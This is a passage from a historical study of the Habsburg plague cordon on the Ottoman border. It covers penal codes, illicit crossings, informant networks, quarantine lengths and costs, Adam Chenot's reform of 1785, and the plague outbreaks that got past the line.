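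The western end of the border complicates this view, because it shows that soldiers could make a border much tighter only if the government wanted them to. The Karlovac district was one of the oldest parts of the Frontier and supplied about 18,000 soldiers, more than all of Transylvania did later. Yet according to the medical historian Peter Borisov, whom Kambič cites, the cordon between the river Una and the Adriatic was completely inadequate until 1752, and plague got through it. Pešalj's own evidence helps to explain why. The district had no permanent stations before 1753, and Vienna was deliberately lenient there because the people depended on Bosnian food. In 1754 and 1760 it let border soldiers who had gone to Bosnia to buy food return without any quarantine. In 1758 it cut the term for other travellers there to fourteen days, a week less than the official minimum.

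### The patent of 1766

On 25 August 1766 Maria Theresa issued a special penal code for breaches of the quarantine rules. Ignorance of the code was no defence, so she ordered it published in all the commonly spoken languages of her lands. During a plague alert, guards had to warn anyone trying to enter by a forbidden path that they would shoot unless he returned to the permitted road. If he refused or used force, they had to kill him and burn the body. Anyone caught after getting through faced a short interrogation and a firing squad, as did anyone who had knowingly helped him.

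Under the harshest clauses, people who forged health papers or used forged ones were to hang, immediately and without a chance of pardon. So were officials who knowingly let them through or released someone early, and anyone who knew of such an offence and failed to report it within twenty-four hours. Innkeepers who took in travellers without papers faced two years of forced labour and the loss of their trade. In effect, this made every inn near the border another checkpoint, because a stranger who had slipped past the towers still needed somewhere to sleep.

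Later laws were milder in most respects. In 1769 the government clarified that people who broke the rules in healthy times should be tried in ordinary criminal courts instead of military ones. A new code of 1805 replaced most of the death sentences with five to ten years of heavy imprisonment, or up to twenty in serious cases. Officials who broke the rules deliberately or for money faced ten to twenty years. Guards still had orders to shoot at anyone who crossed illegally and didn't stop, and during a severe outbreak a summary military court could again order executions. An innkeeper who sheltered a stranger without papers, however, could now get five to ten years in prison, up from two in 1766.

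Kambič thinks strict criminal law very probably contributed to the cordon's success. This is plausible, but a list of penalties is weak evidence, because severe laws often mean that officials expect to catch few offenders. Some of the men enforcing the rules also took bribes from smugglers. According to Pešalj, local and provincial authorities applied the law cautiously because they depended on the same border people to report crossings.

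### How people crossed at Zemun

In the summer of 1762 Vuck Jankovics of Zemun left his wife Milicza and their children and ran away to Ottoman territory with his lover, Stoja Jovanova. The couple met near the town gates, crept down to the river, where an Ottoman boat was waiting by arrangement, and left without anyone noticing. Milicza then asked a friend, Marin Vojkovics, to persuade her husband to come home, and Marin went secretly to Belgrade several times. He went through fields and swamps, and Ottoman subjects who delivered firewood to Zemun took him across and back.

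The authorities found out only in December 1763, when Vuck decided that Stoja's spells over him were broken and came home. People noticed his return at once, because he had been away for a year and a half. Marin received fifty lashes. The records don't give Vuck's sentence, but Pešalj infers from similar cases that it was probably between a few months and a couple of years of hard labour.

Serbia had plague during part of this period, and in December 1762 Vienna announced a closure of the border near Belgrade, so fifty lashes for repeated secret trips was remarkably mild. The case predates the patent of 1766 by three years and therefore cannot show how courts applied it. Later arrests at Zemun are less informative about punishment. In 1769, for example, the authorities arrested a fisherman, Janko Stanojevics Kuriak, for ferrying people over the border at night while pretending to fish.

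An absence or an unfamiliar face usually gave people away. From 1761 the inhabitants of Zemun had orders to report every stranger discreetly to the town magistrate. By 1774 nobody was allowed to approach the border rivers at night or before noon. The authorities also replaced scattered farmhouses in the Frontier with compact villages, partly so that neighbours could watch each other. By the 1780s they were paying informers a third of the value of smuggled goods. In 1778 a Zemun man, Syma Lukics, reported a boatman for negotiating with "Turks", although Lukics didn't know what they had discussed.

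Pešalj argues that this mutual surveillance gave the system most of its strength. He may be right, but the surviving records come from people who were caught or denounced, so we can't use them to work out how many others there were. Marin would probably never have appeared in them if Vuck had stayed in Belgrade. Informers were much better at noticing a deserter or an emigrant than a man who was gone for one night.

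These crossings weakened plague control, because a person could pick up infected fleas in one night in an infected house. But they were dangerous mainly when plague was already just across the river. Plague from Istanbul or Macedonia was more likely to arrive with merchants and their goods. A merchant could hardly take twenty bales of cotton through a swamp in the dark, and he also needed the station's certificate to travel and trade further inside the Monarchy. The traffic that could carry plague a long way was therefore easier to control than the traffic between neighbours, with smuggling somewhere between the two. By the 1830s tobacco, salt, coffee and sugar cost about half as much on the Ottoman side, and one visitor thought the cordon's main purpose was to stop people smuggling them in.

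### Where the news of plague came from

The Ottomans had no health boards that could tell Vienna where plague had broken out. The boards of the Italian ports exchanged news with Vienna, but they were mostly interested in Istanbul and the coasts. The Habsburgs needed to know about the northern Balkans, so they built up several sources of their own.

Habsburg envoys in Istanbul checked reports from the Balkan provinces, and their couriers asked about disease on the road to Zemun. The Transylvanian authorities kept agents, with the princes' knowledge, in Bucharest and Iași, the capitals of Wallachia and Moldavia. In 1750 they sent a surgeon named Stubler to Bucharest on a salary of 500 guldens plus a supplement of 300. That was more than five times what the average employee at the Banovci station earned twenty years later, so Vienna evidently thought good information was worth paying for.

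Border commanders used cheaper informants, whose reports could rest on little evidence. In July 1768 one man spent a few hours in each of the Bosnian towns of Cazin and Krupa, and reported that there was no plague in either town or anywhere else in Bosnia.

The journey that Pešalj documents best began in November 1755, when Johann Paitsch, the director at Pančevo, heard rumours of plague around Niš and Sofia. He chose Dimo Sifkovith, from the nearby village of Omoljica, to investigate. Sifkovith was to go through Niš, Sofia, Pazardzhik and Plovdiv, then to Serres and Thessaloniki in Macedonia, and return via Bitola.

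Sifkovith travelled as a merchant because he had to hide his purpose from the Ottoman authorities. Paitsch gave him sixty guldens for expenses and a hundred piasters as trading capital, to make the disguise convincing. Greek merchants from Grocka, on the Ottoman side, added two hundred piasters. Sifkovith sent reports along the way, returned at the beginning of January 1756, and declared that there was no sign of an epidemic in the central Balkans.

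Two-thirds of his capital thus came from people who wanted this answer. The Grocka merchants hoped to show that the rumours were false and that a longer quarantine was unnecessary. That doesn't mean Sifkovith lied, and the merchants would have gained little from a lie that brought plague to Pančevo and shut the border for months. On 24 December, while Sifkovith was still away, Paitsch sent a second man, George Bullia, to Ražanj to ask about plague around Niš. Bullia returned on 3 January with the same answer, though he was also from Grocka.

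Officials wanted to know which towns were affected, what the symptoms were, how many people were sick and how many had died. In April 1756 a Greek traveller told Paitsch about a disease in the town of Drama that began with a high fever and severe throat pain. It killed some people within a day, but those who survived three days recovered. Descriptions like this gave officials some chance of telling plague from other fevers.

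### Why reports were false

Travellers facing a long quarantine had a reason to distort news of plague, and so did others, because the news affected prices and customs income. In 1759 the Ottoman commander at Kladovo, on the Danube, tried to suppress news of plague in Pazardzhik so that the crossing near Jupalnic would stay open and he could keep collecting customs.

Other people gained from inventing an epidemic. A longer quarantine or a closed station raised the price of Ottoman goods in the Monarchy, which benefited merchants who already had stock there. In October 1769 the Deputation learned that reports of plague in Plovdiv and Pazardzhik, on the main road from Belgrade to Istanbul, were false. Pešalj cites this as an example of merchants inventing outbreaks to hurt their competitors. Some travel writers also accused the princes of Wallachia and Moldavia of spreading plague rumours to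 stop their peasants from emigrating. Pešalj doubts that this worked, because the Habsburgs welcomed immigrants and turned away only the sick.

Until 1785, the system could work despite a fair amount of bad information. If officials missed an outbreak, the ordinary three-week quarantine would still catch most infected travellers, and a false alarm mostly caused delays and lost trade. The reform of that year removed much of this safety margin. After it, if the informants missed an outbreak in Bosnia, an infected traveller could enter without any quarantine. People from places where officials considered plague endemic, such as Istanbul, still spent seven days in quarantine. Goods still spent three weeks in the station, so the danger came mainly from people and their clothes.

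### One station closed, its neighbour open

Good information also let Vienna avoid closing the whole border. Port officials could hold a ship from a plague town for forty-two days and release one from a healthy town after twenty-one. Land cordons elsewhere in Europe usually treated all travellers as if they came from an infected place. The Habsburgs instead set different rules for different sections of the border. In 1761, when there was plague in Moldavia, they closed the stations facing it, kept those facing Wallachia open with forty-two days' quarantine, and required twenty-eight days farther west.

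This was sensible as long as travellers couldn't easily go around to the more lenient station. In the 1730s, merchants who disliked the strict rules at Paraćin, the main station on the road from Istanbul to Vienna, had moved their trade to Negotin and Calafat. An order of June 1756 was meant to prevent this by applying the rule according to where travellers came from. Pančevo had to refuse everyone from Wallachia but could still admit people from other provinces after forty-two days. This worked only if the director's questioning established where each traveller had come from.

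Some of the differences between stations did not come from good information. Zemun and Pančevo were 25 to 30 kilometres apart and both faced Belgrade, so plague in the city threatened them about equally. Yet in the summer of 1759 Zemun was open while Pančevo was closed. The two stations belonged to different provinces, Slavonia and the Banat, each with its own sanitary authority. Pešalj regards the varying rules as evidence that Vienna wanted to disrupt travel as little as possible. That seems right for the border as a whole, but poor coordination is just as likely an explanation for these two stations. In January 1755 Paitsch received an order dated the 7th to raise the quarantine to forty-two days, and another dated the 8th to leave it at twenty-one.

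### What the Ottomans accepted and what they disputed

Ottoman officials knew quarantine from Venice and did not object to it in principle. They accepted that travelers would wait the usual periods, that goods would be cleaned and that people with plague symptoms would be turned away. But they objected to quarantines longer than forty-two days and to closures lasting months, because the treaties between the two empires guaranteed free travel and trade.

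Uneven closures annoyed the Ottoman governors most. The closures of 1759 diverted trade from Vidin to Belgrade, and the pasha of Vidin protested. Abdi Pasha, the governor of Belgrade, also complained in 1762, adding that his customs revenue was supposed to support the imperial library in Istanbul.

The two sides wrote to each other almost daily, mostly about debts and minor offences. Habsburg generals told the neighbouring pashas whenever they changed the quarantine period or closed a station, so that the pashas could warn their merchants. In December 1762 the Deputation apologised to the governor of Belgrade for giving him short notice.

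Small matters of courtesy could still turn into disputes. In early 1761 the governor of Vidin took offence because officials in the Banat would not let his messenger travel on to Temesvár without quarantine. The Deputation backed the officials but stopped them sending a long justification, because it believed the Ottoman court searched every word of such letters for an admission of guilt. It told them to send short, almost identical replies about peace, trade and the harm plague would do to both.

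Officials in Vienna could be more accommodating than their generals. The peace treaty of 1739 allowed boats to be towed upstream from whichever bank was more convenient. In late summer 1762, during an epidemic, the pasha of Belgrade asked to tow barges along the Habsburg bank and to fill some of them with Habsburg wheat. Count Mercy, the commander in Slavonia, drafted a refusal and sent it to Vienna for approval. The Deputation was relieved that the pasha had never received it. The treaty allowed the towing, soldiers could follow the barges at a distance to keep people away, and the wheat could be handed over without contact. The two sides also had practical reasons to stay on good terms, since the garrison in Belgrade ate Habsburg wheat and the people of Zemun burned Ottoman firewood.

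The Ottoman worry about fortifications, which blocked the plans for a preliminary station near Belgrade, also delayed repairs at Zemun. In spring 1753 logs arrived there to replace the old palisades, including the fence between the quarantine station and the town. People from Belgrade crossed the border and shouted insults at the town's commander from in front of the palisades. The Ottoman foreign minister promised to punish them but insisted that the work stop. Vienna gave way, and the Habsburgs did not replace the fence, which stood at the busiest crossing on the border, until 1769, when the Ottomans were losing a war against Russia and did not want a quarrel with Vienna as well.

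## What did the cordon cost, and who wanted it loosened?

In 1762, during a plague in Serbia, border soldiers on the cordon received an allowance of two kreuzer, apparently per day, or one gulden a month. Pešalj calculates that paying this to the full plague-time guard for a year would have cost more than 120,000 guldens, about thirty-six times the total salaries of the twenty-three employees at the Banovci station in 1770. The government paid the guards nothing in years without plague, and it could hardly have afforded proper wages.

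### Service in return for land

A border soldier served in return for the plot his family farmed, and he covered his own costs on duty. His taxes went towards his officers' salaries, and he had to help build the watchtowers, patrol paths and officers' quarters. He was paid only when on campaign outside the Frontier, and even then he cost about a quarter as much as a regular soldier.

Hietzinger's 1823 handbook puts the average service in a healthy year at 150 days, including 52 on the cordon. Military exercises took another 48, and Bronza gives 49.5 for duties with the regiment. Pešalj gives 42 for the regiment, which doesn't add up to his own total. In healthy times the line needed at least 4,179 men all year, so the Frontier had to supply about 1.5 million days of work, not counting the time the men spent walking to their posts.

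Cordon duty was unevenly spread. The Lika and Ogulin regiments and the two regiments of the Banal district, all in Croatia, each had fewer than 200 men on the cordon at a time, while regiments in Slavonia and parts of Transylvania needed more than 400. Plague alerts made the differences worse. In 1817 the average soldier of the Gradiška regiment in Slavonia spent 262 days in service, 168 of them on the cordon, which left him 103 days for his farm. His family could do some of the farm work without him, but several of the worst alerts of the previous century had begun in summer, when farms most needed grown men.

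The men also had little choice about serving. Contemporaries often called them free peasants, but in 1786 a writer named Engel objected that they were very far from free, because they could not choose a civilian career for themselves or their sons. Pešalj largely agrees with Engel, though he thinks calling them serfs of the state would be an exaggeration. Officers disliked the cordon as well. Imbro Tkalac, who visited his brother there as a boy in 1834, found him living fifty steps from the boundary in a room with a bed, a table and a chair, reading Walter Scott to relieve his boredom.

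### What the merchants paid

The stations covered their costs mainly by charging merchants for unpacking, cleaning, repacking and sealing their goods, and they also leased out the inns. In 1821 they brought the treasury a surplus of 119,388 guldens, which Pešalj calls a 69 percent profit. If he means 69 percent of receipts, the stations took in about 173,000 guldens and spent about 54,000. The stations in Slavonia earned the most, those in Transylvania roughly broke even, and only the two in the Karlovac district needed a subsidy.

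The cordon showed a profit only because these accounts left out the cost of the guards. Dividing the whole surplus of 1821 among 4,179 guards would have given each about 29 guldens for the year, while the average employee at Banovci had earned 143 guldens in 1770.

Ottoman merchants thought the cleaning fees were a hidden tax. The fees came on top of the three percent the treaties allowed, and they varied from station to station. In October 1742 the War Council passed on a complaint from merchants in Transylvania, and the Sanitary Court Commission ordered a review. In the Banat a senior tax inspector, Leopold Philipp Lagler, worked through the list of goods with the director at Mehadia. He admitted that some fees were high because the cleaning was hard work, and others because the goods were valuable and their owners could pay. He drew up a new tariff after consulting merchants at Mehadia,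 and three Ottoman Greek merchants then signed a note saying they found it reasonable.

By admitting this, Lagler in effect conceded the merchants' point. Stations that depended on cleaning fees had a reason to clean more than necessary, which may be why Mehadia was still charging to wash clean wool eight years later.

Delay also cost money, though fairly little for the goods alone. If a merchant borrowed at six percent a year to buy his cotton, forty-two days in a warehouse cost him about 0.7 percent of its value in interest, much less than the customs duty. He also lost his own time and risked a fall in prices before he got the cotton back. A closure was much worse, because he couldn't know when it would end.

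According to Pešalj, trade between the empires grew throughout the century and peaked between 1775 and 1815. Bronza argues that the long quarantines drastically reduced movement and held trade back until the reform of 1785, and they must have discouraged some merchants. But the peak period began ten years before the reform. The growth of the textile industry, which needed Ottoman cotton, evidently affected trade more than the length of quarantine did.

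### The hunger in Lika

The people of Lika, a poor district at the western end of the Frontier, depended on grain from Bosnia. When plague spread through Bosnia in the summer of 1763, the Sanitary Court Deputation stopped all traffic across that part of the border. The Deputation expected food shortages, but told the War Council that shortages were better than letting the infection in, since the treasury would compensate people for them.

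Money was little use to people who could not get food. Baron Beck, the commanding general in Karlovac, explained in December that Lika's regiments had to import grain even in good years and that the army's stores were too small to feed them. He could not send grain from Karlovac because in midwinter the packhorses would eat most or all of what they carried. By then plague had also broken out in Venetian Dalmatia, and Beck had closed that border too. Georg Homolich, the acting administrator of the port of Senj, treated Lika itself as suspect and cut it off from the coast, where its people collected the salt they normally exchanged for grain. Beck and his staff feared that the whole population would leave for Bosnia or Dalmatia, both of which had plague.

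Three bad harvests followed, leaving only a third of the Karlovac district's soldiers fit for service, or roughly 6,000 of the usual 18,000 or so. In 1766 the authorities allocated 3,534 men to the district's section of the cordon in times of plague, a number that may include relief guards. The next serious alert would have taken more than half of the men still fit to serve. The harvests were partly to blame, but the closure had clearly weakened the population that supplied the cordon's guards.

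The Deputation didn't have to choose between plague and hunger. In 1768 it approved markets without contact for the Karlovac district, and such markets would have let people exchange salt for grain in 1763 too, at little extra risk. The Deputation could still argue that an epidemic would have been worse than the hunger. In September 1764 Maria Theresa ordered public prayers of thanks because her lands had escaped the plague in Bosnia, and the Karlovac district was among the places that had to hold them. Without a count of the people who died of hunger, it is hard to weigh those deaths against the protection from plague.

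### Other reasons to keep the line

The army and the treasury used the cordon for their own purposes. In the eighteenth century Vienna was trying to increase its population, so the guards also looked for people leaving without permission, especially emigrants, deserters and criminals on the run. By the 1820s they were also supposed to keep out undesirable immigrants. In a description from 1835, emigration is no longer much of a problem, and the concern is instead smugglers and "good for nothings" coming in.

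The 1823 rules for the guard show how far these purposes had become part of the system. The army raised the number of men to the middle level when there was plague in distant Ottoman provinces or political disorder in the provinces next to the border. Refugees from disorder can bring plague, but it is hard to believe that the rule about disorder was mainly meant to stop disease.

These other purposes needed guards but not quarantine. A sentry could stop a deserter whether or not merchants had to spend three weeks at Zemun. The army and the customs service therefore lost very little when quarantine was later shortened, which made the change easier. These purposes also help explain why the guards stayed on the line in healthy times after 1785, when most travellers no longer had to wait.

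The Habsburg government also used disease control as an excuse for taking territory from Poland. In 1769 its troops occupied Spiš, a group of towns that a king of Hungary had pledged to Poland in 1412, and in 1770 they advanced into the Polish districts around Nowy Targ and Nowy Sącz. The government presented the new line as a cordon against the disorder and plague in Poland, and it kept the land when Poland's neighbours partitioned the country in 1772. Plague was a real danger in the region, but protecting Hungary from it did not require a cordon on Polish soil.

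### How quarantine reached 168 days

The officials who kept lengthening the quarantine mostly saw themselves as helping trade, because they were comparing a long quarantine with a closed border. In August 1754, for example, the nearest known plague was in Istanbul and southern Macedonia, far from the Banat. The rules prescribed twenty-eight days in such circumstances, but the authorities imposed fifty-six, counting the first fourteen as a trial period. They raised the quarantine to fifty days in 1758 and back to fifty-six in 1759.

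Goods had to wait even longer. In November 1766 the Deputation ordered quarantines of up to eighty-four days for cotton and wool. In times of plague, at crossings with a preliminary station, it allowed eighty-four days in each of the two stations, or 168 in all. For a merchant who had borrowed at six percent to buy the goods, the interest alone over that time would have come to 2.8 percent of their value, nearly as much as a second customs duty.

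Officials probably found it hard to stop adding days to the quarantine because they bore little of the cost. An official who added two weeks could annoy merchants, but nobody would blame him for an epidemic. Most of the pressure for shorter quarantines came from the Ottomans, who had limited success until the late 1760s.

The Deputation finally changed course on its own initiative. In October 1769, while discussing measures against Poland, it reviewed its own order of 1766 and admitted that the result was absurd. No other state kept anything in quarantine for longer than forty-two days, which was already double the longest incubation period that Habsburg physicians accepted. The General Sanitary Normative of January 1770 restored the forty-two-day maximum. Three weeks later the Deputation ordered an end to the two-stage system, and officials turned to improving the cleaning and keeping travellers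 apart.

### Did travellers ever have to wait 84 days?

Bronza, following Erna Lesky's 1957 article, writes that in the 1760s travellers had to spend 84 days in quarantine when plague was at the border, 42 when officials suspected it and 21 when there was none. Pešalj gives a maximum of 42 days for the same period.

The orders and lists from individual stations support Pešalj. Even during the plague in Moldavia in 1761, the stations that stayed open required no more than forty-two days of quarantine. The director at Pančevo, which had no preliminary station, listed the people who arrived in 1768 and 1769. According to the list's title, some of them came under a forty-two-day quarantine and the rest under a twenty-one-day one.

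The figure of eighty-four days most likely comes from the four crossings with paired stations. Pešalj notes that a stay in the two-stage system could last that long, which equals two full quarantines of forty-two days. Eighty-four days was therefore probably the maximum at those crossings, and never the normal term along the border. Somebody may instead have confused the rule for travellers with the eighty-four days for cotton, but Pešalj's note makes the first explanation more likely.

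### Adam Chenot's proposal

Adam Chenot, a physician from Luxembourg, worked for the sanitary administration in Transylvania. In 1764 he complained that the long quarantines had no medical justification and needlessly burdened trade. Two years later he published a Latin treatise on plague, *Tractatus de Peste*, in Vienna. He also wrote a history of the Transylvanian epidemic of 1770 and 1771, *Historia pestis Transilvanicae*, which appeared in 1799, ten years after his death.

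Chenot followed plague cases inside the border stations, a good place to study the disease because the staff knew when each person had arrived and could see whom he lived with. He concluded that people caught plague only by touching someone ill or by using clothes that a plague victim had recently worn. If he was right, healthy travellers with clean clothes and most bales of cotton posed no danger.

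Chenot found a supporter in Joseph II, Maria Theresa's son and co-ruler, who visited the Transylvanian stations in 1773. Joseph decided that forty-two days of quarantine was harming trade and production, and he encouraged Chenot to submit a proposal. Chenot suggested that when there was no plague in Ottoman Europe, travellers should only have to bathe and have their clothes washed before continuing.

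The table compares his proposal with the code of 1770 and the compromise that Joseph eventually obtained. It gives the quarantine in days.

| | Healthy times | Suspicious times | Plague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of 1770, people and goods | 21 | 28 | 42 |
| Chenot's proposal, people and goods | none | 10 | 20 |
| Compromise of 1785, people | none | 10 | 20 |
| Compromise of 1785, goods | 21 | 28 | 42 |

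(Bronza gives twenty-one days instead of twenty for people in times of plague after 1785. The difference is too small to matter.)

### The medical faculty's objections

The medical faculty of Vienna University, which advised the government on the proposal, rejected it once in 1775 and five times between 1779 and 1784. It remained opposed even after Joseph brought Chenot to Vienna to defend his ideas in person. Pešalj, whose account of the dispute relies mainly on a 1956 article by Lesky, says the proposal went against the medical consensus and international standards.

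The consensus was closer to Chenot on the length of quarantine than the refusals suggest. If plague always appeared within twenty-one days, then twenty days was nearly enough for a traveller even in the worst of times, and the other three weeks were only a safety margin. Chenot's opponents had a better case against abolishing quarantine in healthy times, because it protected against plague that the informants had missed, and one such mistake could do far more harm than years of delay.

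Under Chenot's proposal, a traveller infected on the road could still pass through while he was incubating the disease. Chenot's best reply was that travellers would bathe and have their clothes washed. On his theory, the traveller could not infect anyone until he fell ill, which modern medicine mostly supports, and washing his clothes in hot water would have killed any infected fleas. Chenot did not know about fleas, but his proposal dealt with them better than a short wait without washing would have.

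Chenot's argument was much weaker for goods. The servants at Zemun who caught plague in 1768 had been sleeping on fleeces, not on clothes that a sick person had recently worn. Chenot could have answered that someone with plague had slept on the fleeces or handled them on the way. That may be true, but it would not have helped him much, because station staff could not know who had slept on a fleece in Macedonia and would still have had to treat every fleece as dangerous.

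Chenot's observations also couldn't rule out other ways of catching plague. Among people sharing a room, infection by fleas would have looked to him very much like infection by touch. He was right that a casual meeting with a healthy person was almost harmless, but he went too far in inferring that cotton and wool were harmless as well.

### Kaunitz and the compromise

Prince Kaunitz, who ran Habsburg foreign policy, opposed the reform, arguing that other European states, particularly the Italian ones, would think the new rules too lax. This was a serious objection even if the new rules were safe. If Venice stopped accepting Habsburg health certificates, it could hold travellers and goods from the Monarchy in its own quarantine. Merchants would then lose what they had gained from the looser rules on the Ottoman border.

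Chenot could not answer this objection with medicine, because the Italians might react as Kaunitz predicted even if Chenot's theory was right. Joseph had to find a political answer. He had ruled alone since his mother's death in 1780, but he got only part of his reform, and not until March 1785.

People got the short quarantine terms that Chenot had proposed, except for the seven days for travellers from Istanbul and similar places, while goods stayed under the old rules. To placate other states, the government did not write the change into law and applied it only on the land border. The ports, which mattered most to the Italian boards, kept the longer quarantine. Foreign governments could presumably still have learned of the change from any merchant who had crossed at Zemun.

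The compromise was better than either side's original position. It shortened the wait for travellers, where Chenot's evidence was strongest, and kept it for cotton and wool, where the Zemun cases were evidence against his view. Nobody seems to have chosen this split for biological reasons.

Merchants gained less from the shorter quarantines than the reduced times suggest, because a cotton merchant could now leave the station but had to leave his cotton behind. The border soldiers gained almost nothing. If all eighteen stations had been as busy as Pančevo was in the 1750s, abolishing the three-week quarantine would have saved travellers about 120,000 days a year. In 1823, guarding the border still took about 1.5 million days of unpaid work, even in a year without plague.

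## When did plague get past the cordon?

Plague entered Habsburg territory at least five times, and probably six, after the cordon became permanent. The worst epidemic began in 1737, during the war in which the first cordon collapsed, and reached Buda, the capital of Hungary. Later epidemics were much smaller, but one killed more than half the people of Irig, a market town in Syrmia (the eastern end of Slavonia, between the Danube and the Sava).

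How badly these outbreaks reflect on the cordon depends on the standard used. The strictest standard is that nobody behind the line catches plague. A looser one allows some cases but requires plague to stay within the frontier provinces of Croatia, Slavonia, the Banat and Transylvania. The loosest requires only that there be no epidemic in the core of the Monarchy, meaning Vienna, Bohemia and the Austrian provinces.

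The first two outbreaks in the table date from the time of the temporary cordons. The distances are approximate and run in a straight line from the nearest stretch of the Ottoman border.

| Date | Where | How it got in | Recorded deaths | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1709–1713 | Hungary, Austria, Bohemia | Part of a wider epidemic in eastern Europe | Over 500,000 in Hungary, from plague and pox | Vienna, 350 km | Unclear |
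| 1717–1719 | Transylvania, Hungary, northern Serbia | Unclear | – | Hungary | Temporary cordons kept it out of Austria |
| 1737–1744 | Transylvania, Banat, Slavonia, Hungary | From Wallachia in wartime, then with troops | 41,622 in Transylvania; perhaps 310,000 in Hungary | Buda, 300 km, and on to the edge of Lower Austria | Inner cordons and the end of the war |
| 1755–1756 | Transylvania, Bereg County | Probably over the Carpathians | 4,000 | Bereg, 200 km | Unclear |
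| 1770–1771 | Transylvania | Probably from Wallachia or Moldavia | Fewer than before | Within Transylvania | Unclear |
| 1795–1796 | Syrmia | Across the Sava | 3,435 to 4,705 | Vukovar, 40 km | Inner cordons |
| 1813 | Brașov, in Transylvania | Probably from Wallachia | – | 25 km | Unclear |
| 1815–1816 | Jasenovac and Dubica | Probably from Bosnia | – | On the border itself | Unclear |

### The temporary cordons, 1709 to 1719

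Between 1677 and 1716 plague repeatedly entered Croatia and Slavonia from Hungary, Styria, Serbia and Bosnia. According to Skenderović's *Epidemije kuge u Banskoj Hrvatskoj i Slavoniji*, these epidemics led the Monarchy to begin organising a common defence. *Short history of epidemics in Hungary until the Great Cholera Epidemic* (Schultheisz, 1997) describes a royal decree of 23 November 1709 that ordered a long list of Hungarian towns to set up quarantine stations and plague hospitals. In 1710 the government closed off infected regions, sent cavalry to patrol their edges and directed travellers to the stations.

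These measures slowed the epidemic but did not stop it. It spread through Inner Austria (Styria and its neighbours), Upper Austria and Bohemia, and reached Vienna in 1712 according to Pešalj or in 1713 according to Skenderović. The later date looks more likely, because Schultheisz also records plague in 1713 in Pozsony (now Bratislava), some sixty kilometres away. A guarded Ottoman border might not have kept this epidemic out, because plague also reached Russia, Sweden and the North Sea coast between 1703 and 1716, so the Monarchy was exposed on several sides.

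In 1719 similar cordons did protect Vienna, Austria and Bohemia. The government had a much easier task, since the Hungarian rebellion was long over and the war with the Ottomans had ended a year earlier. Provinces on the wrong side of these cordons suffered badly. Schultheisz writes that almost half the population of Transylvania died between 1711 and 1719, which is hard to believe of a whole province. An eyewitness account from Brașov, edited by Hadry in *Der Tod in Kronstadt 1717-1719*, gives detailed figures for that town, which are rare for the period. The book's subtitle calls this the last great plague in Transylvania, but the province had a very severe one twenty years later.

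### The collapse of 1737 to 1739

The first permanent cordon worked well in peacetime. Pešalj finds no major outbreak between its foundation and 1737. Bronza lists epidemics in 1726 and from 1729 to 1732 but gives no places or death tolls, so these epidemics may have been small. In 1726 the Sanitary Court Commission also set up reserve cordons well behind the border, on the Tisza, Sava, Drava, Una and Kupa rivers. These had their own guard posts, patrols and stations, and every traveller had to show a health certificate.

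War with the Ottomans began in the summer of 1737. In October Vienna heard of plague in Banja Luka, in Bosnia, but the infection that did most of the damage entered at the other end of the border. Feneşan (2025), in *Epidemia de ciumă din Banatul Timișoarei și din Transilvania din 1738*, reports that it spread from Wallachia to the districts of Brașov and Sibiu in southern Transylvania in late autumn, while the armies were fighting. A battalion of Grünne's infantry regiment then brought plague to the Banat when it moved from Transylvania to the garrison at Timișoara. Schultheisz also blames Austrian troops for the epidemic, but says they carried it from Moldavia.

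No border station could have stopped that battalion, because it was marching from one Habsburg province to another. Only an inner cordon could have, and the army would have had to let its reinforcements be quarantined during a war.

Around the turn of the year the Commission drew a new inner cordon along the Tisza, the Mureș and the Danube. These rivers surround the Banat on three sides, so the cordon was meant to protect Hungary from provinces that already had plague. In March 1738, as Ottoman forces advanced, the Habsburgs moved their main border station from Paraćin to Jagodina, about twenty kilometres back along the road, and soon abandoned it. They opened makeshift stations farther back, at Pančevo that summer and at Brod by November. In February 1739 the Commission ordered the commander of Belgrade to build a plague hospital across the Sava, near Zemun.

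Plague entered Buda in March 1739, despite new inner cordons, boat patrols and double quarantine. The same epidemic killed half the people of Požega, in Slavonia. Maksić (2023), in *Prilog poznavanju prilika u Vukovaru tijekom epidemije kuge 1795/96*, cites Skenderović's explanation that the townspeople did not leave in time, and then a cordon around the town kept them in. In Syrmia, 6,089 people died on the Odescalchi family's estate.

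Plague killed about 41,622 people in Transylvania in 1738 and 1739, while another 6,632 caught it and survived (Sorescu-Iudean and Dumanescu 2025), so 86 percent of the known cases were fatal. The ECDC puts the death rate for untreated bubonic plague at 70 percent at most, so officials probably missed many people who recovered, though some of the cases may have been pneumonic plague, which is deadlier.

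The war ended in September 1739, and plague stopped at the borders of Lower Austria, just short of Vienna. The epidemic lasted until March 1740 in Transylvania and August 1740 in Slavonia and Syrmia. Pešalj concludes that the wartime quarantines only slowed it, and that stopping it required peace and a stable border.

Hungary still had plague after the war ended. Schultheisz lists more country-wide epidemics in 1742 and 1744. He gives 310,000 deaths for 1744, though that number makes more sense as a total for the years since 1737. The authorities closed Debrecen, in eastern Hungary, for most of a year from May 1739 and again in the winter of 1742–43. By then, all the new border stations were working. Plague may have come back from Serbia, which had an epidemic in 1742, or it may have survived inside Hungary since the war, in which case the border stations could not have stopped it.

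### Transylvania after 1740

In 1752 Dr Grosse warned that the peasant guards left Transylvania practically open to anyone who knew the paths. Plague broke out there in 1755 and, according to Schultheisz, killed 4,000 people that year and the next in Transylvania and Bereg, a county in north-eastern Hungary. Bereg did not touch the Ottoman border, so plague had reached it through either Transylvania or Poland.

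Plague returned to Transylvania in 1770 and 1771, during a war between Russia and the Ottomans in which the Habsburgs stayed neutral. The Monarchy had no sanitary posts on its north-eastern border when the war began, but it set them up within months. Balázs and Foley call the war a crucial test of the quarantine system and consider the result highly successful. It probably was for Hungary and the lands farther west, but the epidemic in Transylvania was serious enough for Chenot, who became the province's chief physician, to write a book about it.

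Fewer people died this time than in the earlier epidemics, and there is no sign that plague left the province. Border soldiers had replaced the peasant guards by then, so the Military Frontier may have helped. It is hard to be sure with only one outbreak before the change and one after it.

Schultheisz lists no plague in Transylvania in the 1780s and only scattered cases in 1795. His list is weak evidence that the province was free of plague, because it omits the epidemic in Syrmia, which killed thousands.

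### How plague went unrecognised in Irig

In the summer of 1795 plague crossed the Sava and appeared in Krnješevci, a village of the Military Frontier about twenty kilometres north of the river. Serbia had an epidemic that year, according to *Suzbijanje epidemija u novovekovnoj Srbiji* (2022), but it is unclear how the infection got across. The reform of 1785 had ended quarantine for people in healthy times, so an infected traveller could have entered legally if news of the epidemic came late. A smuggler could also have carried the infection across, in which case the length of the quarantine would have made no difference.

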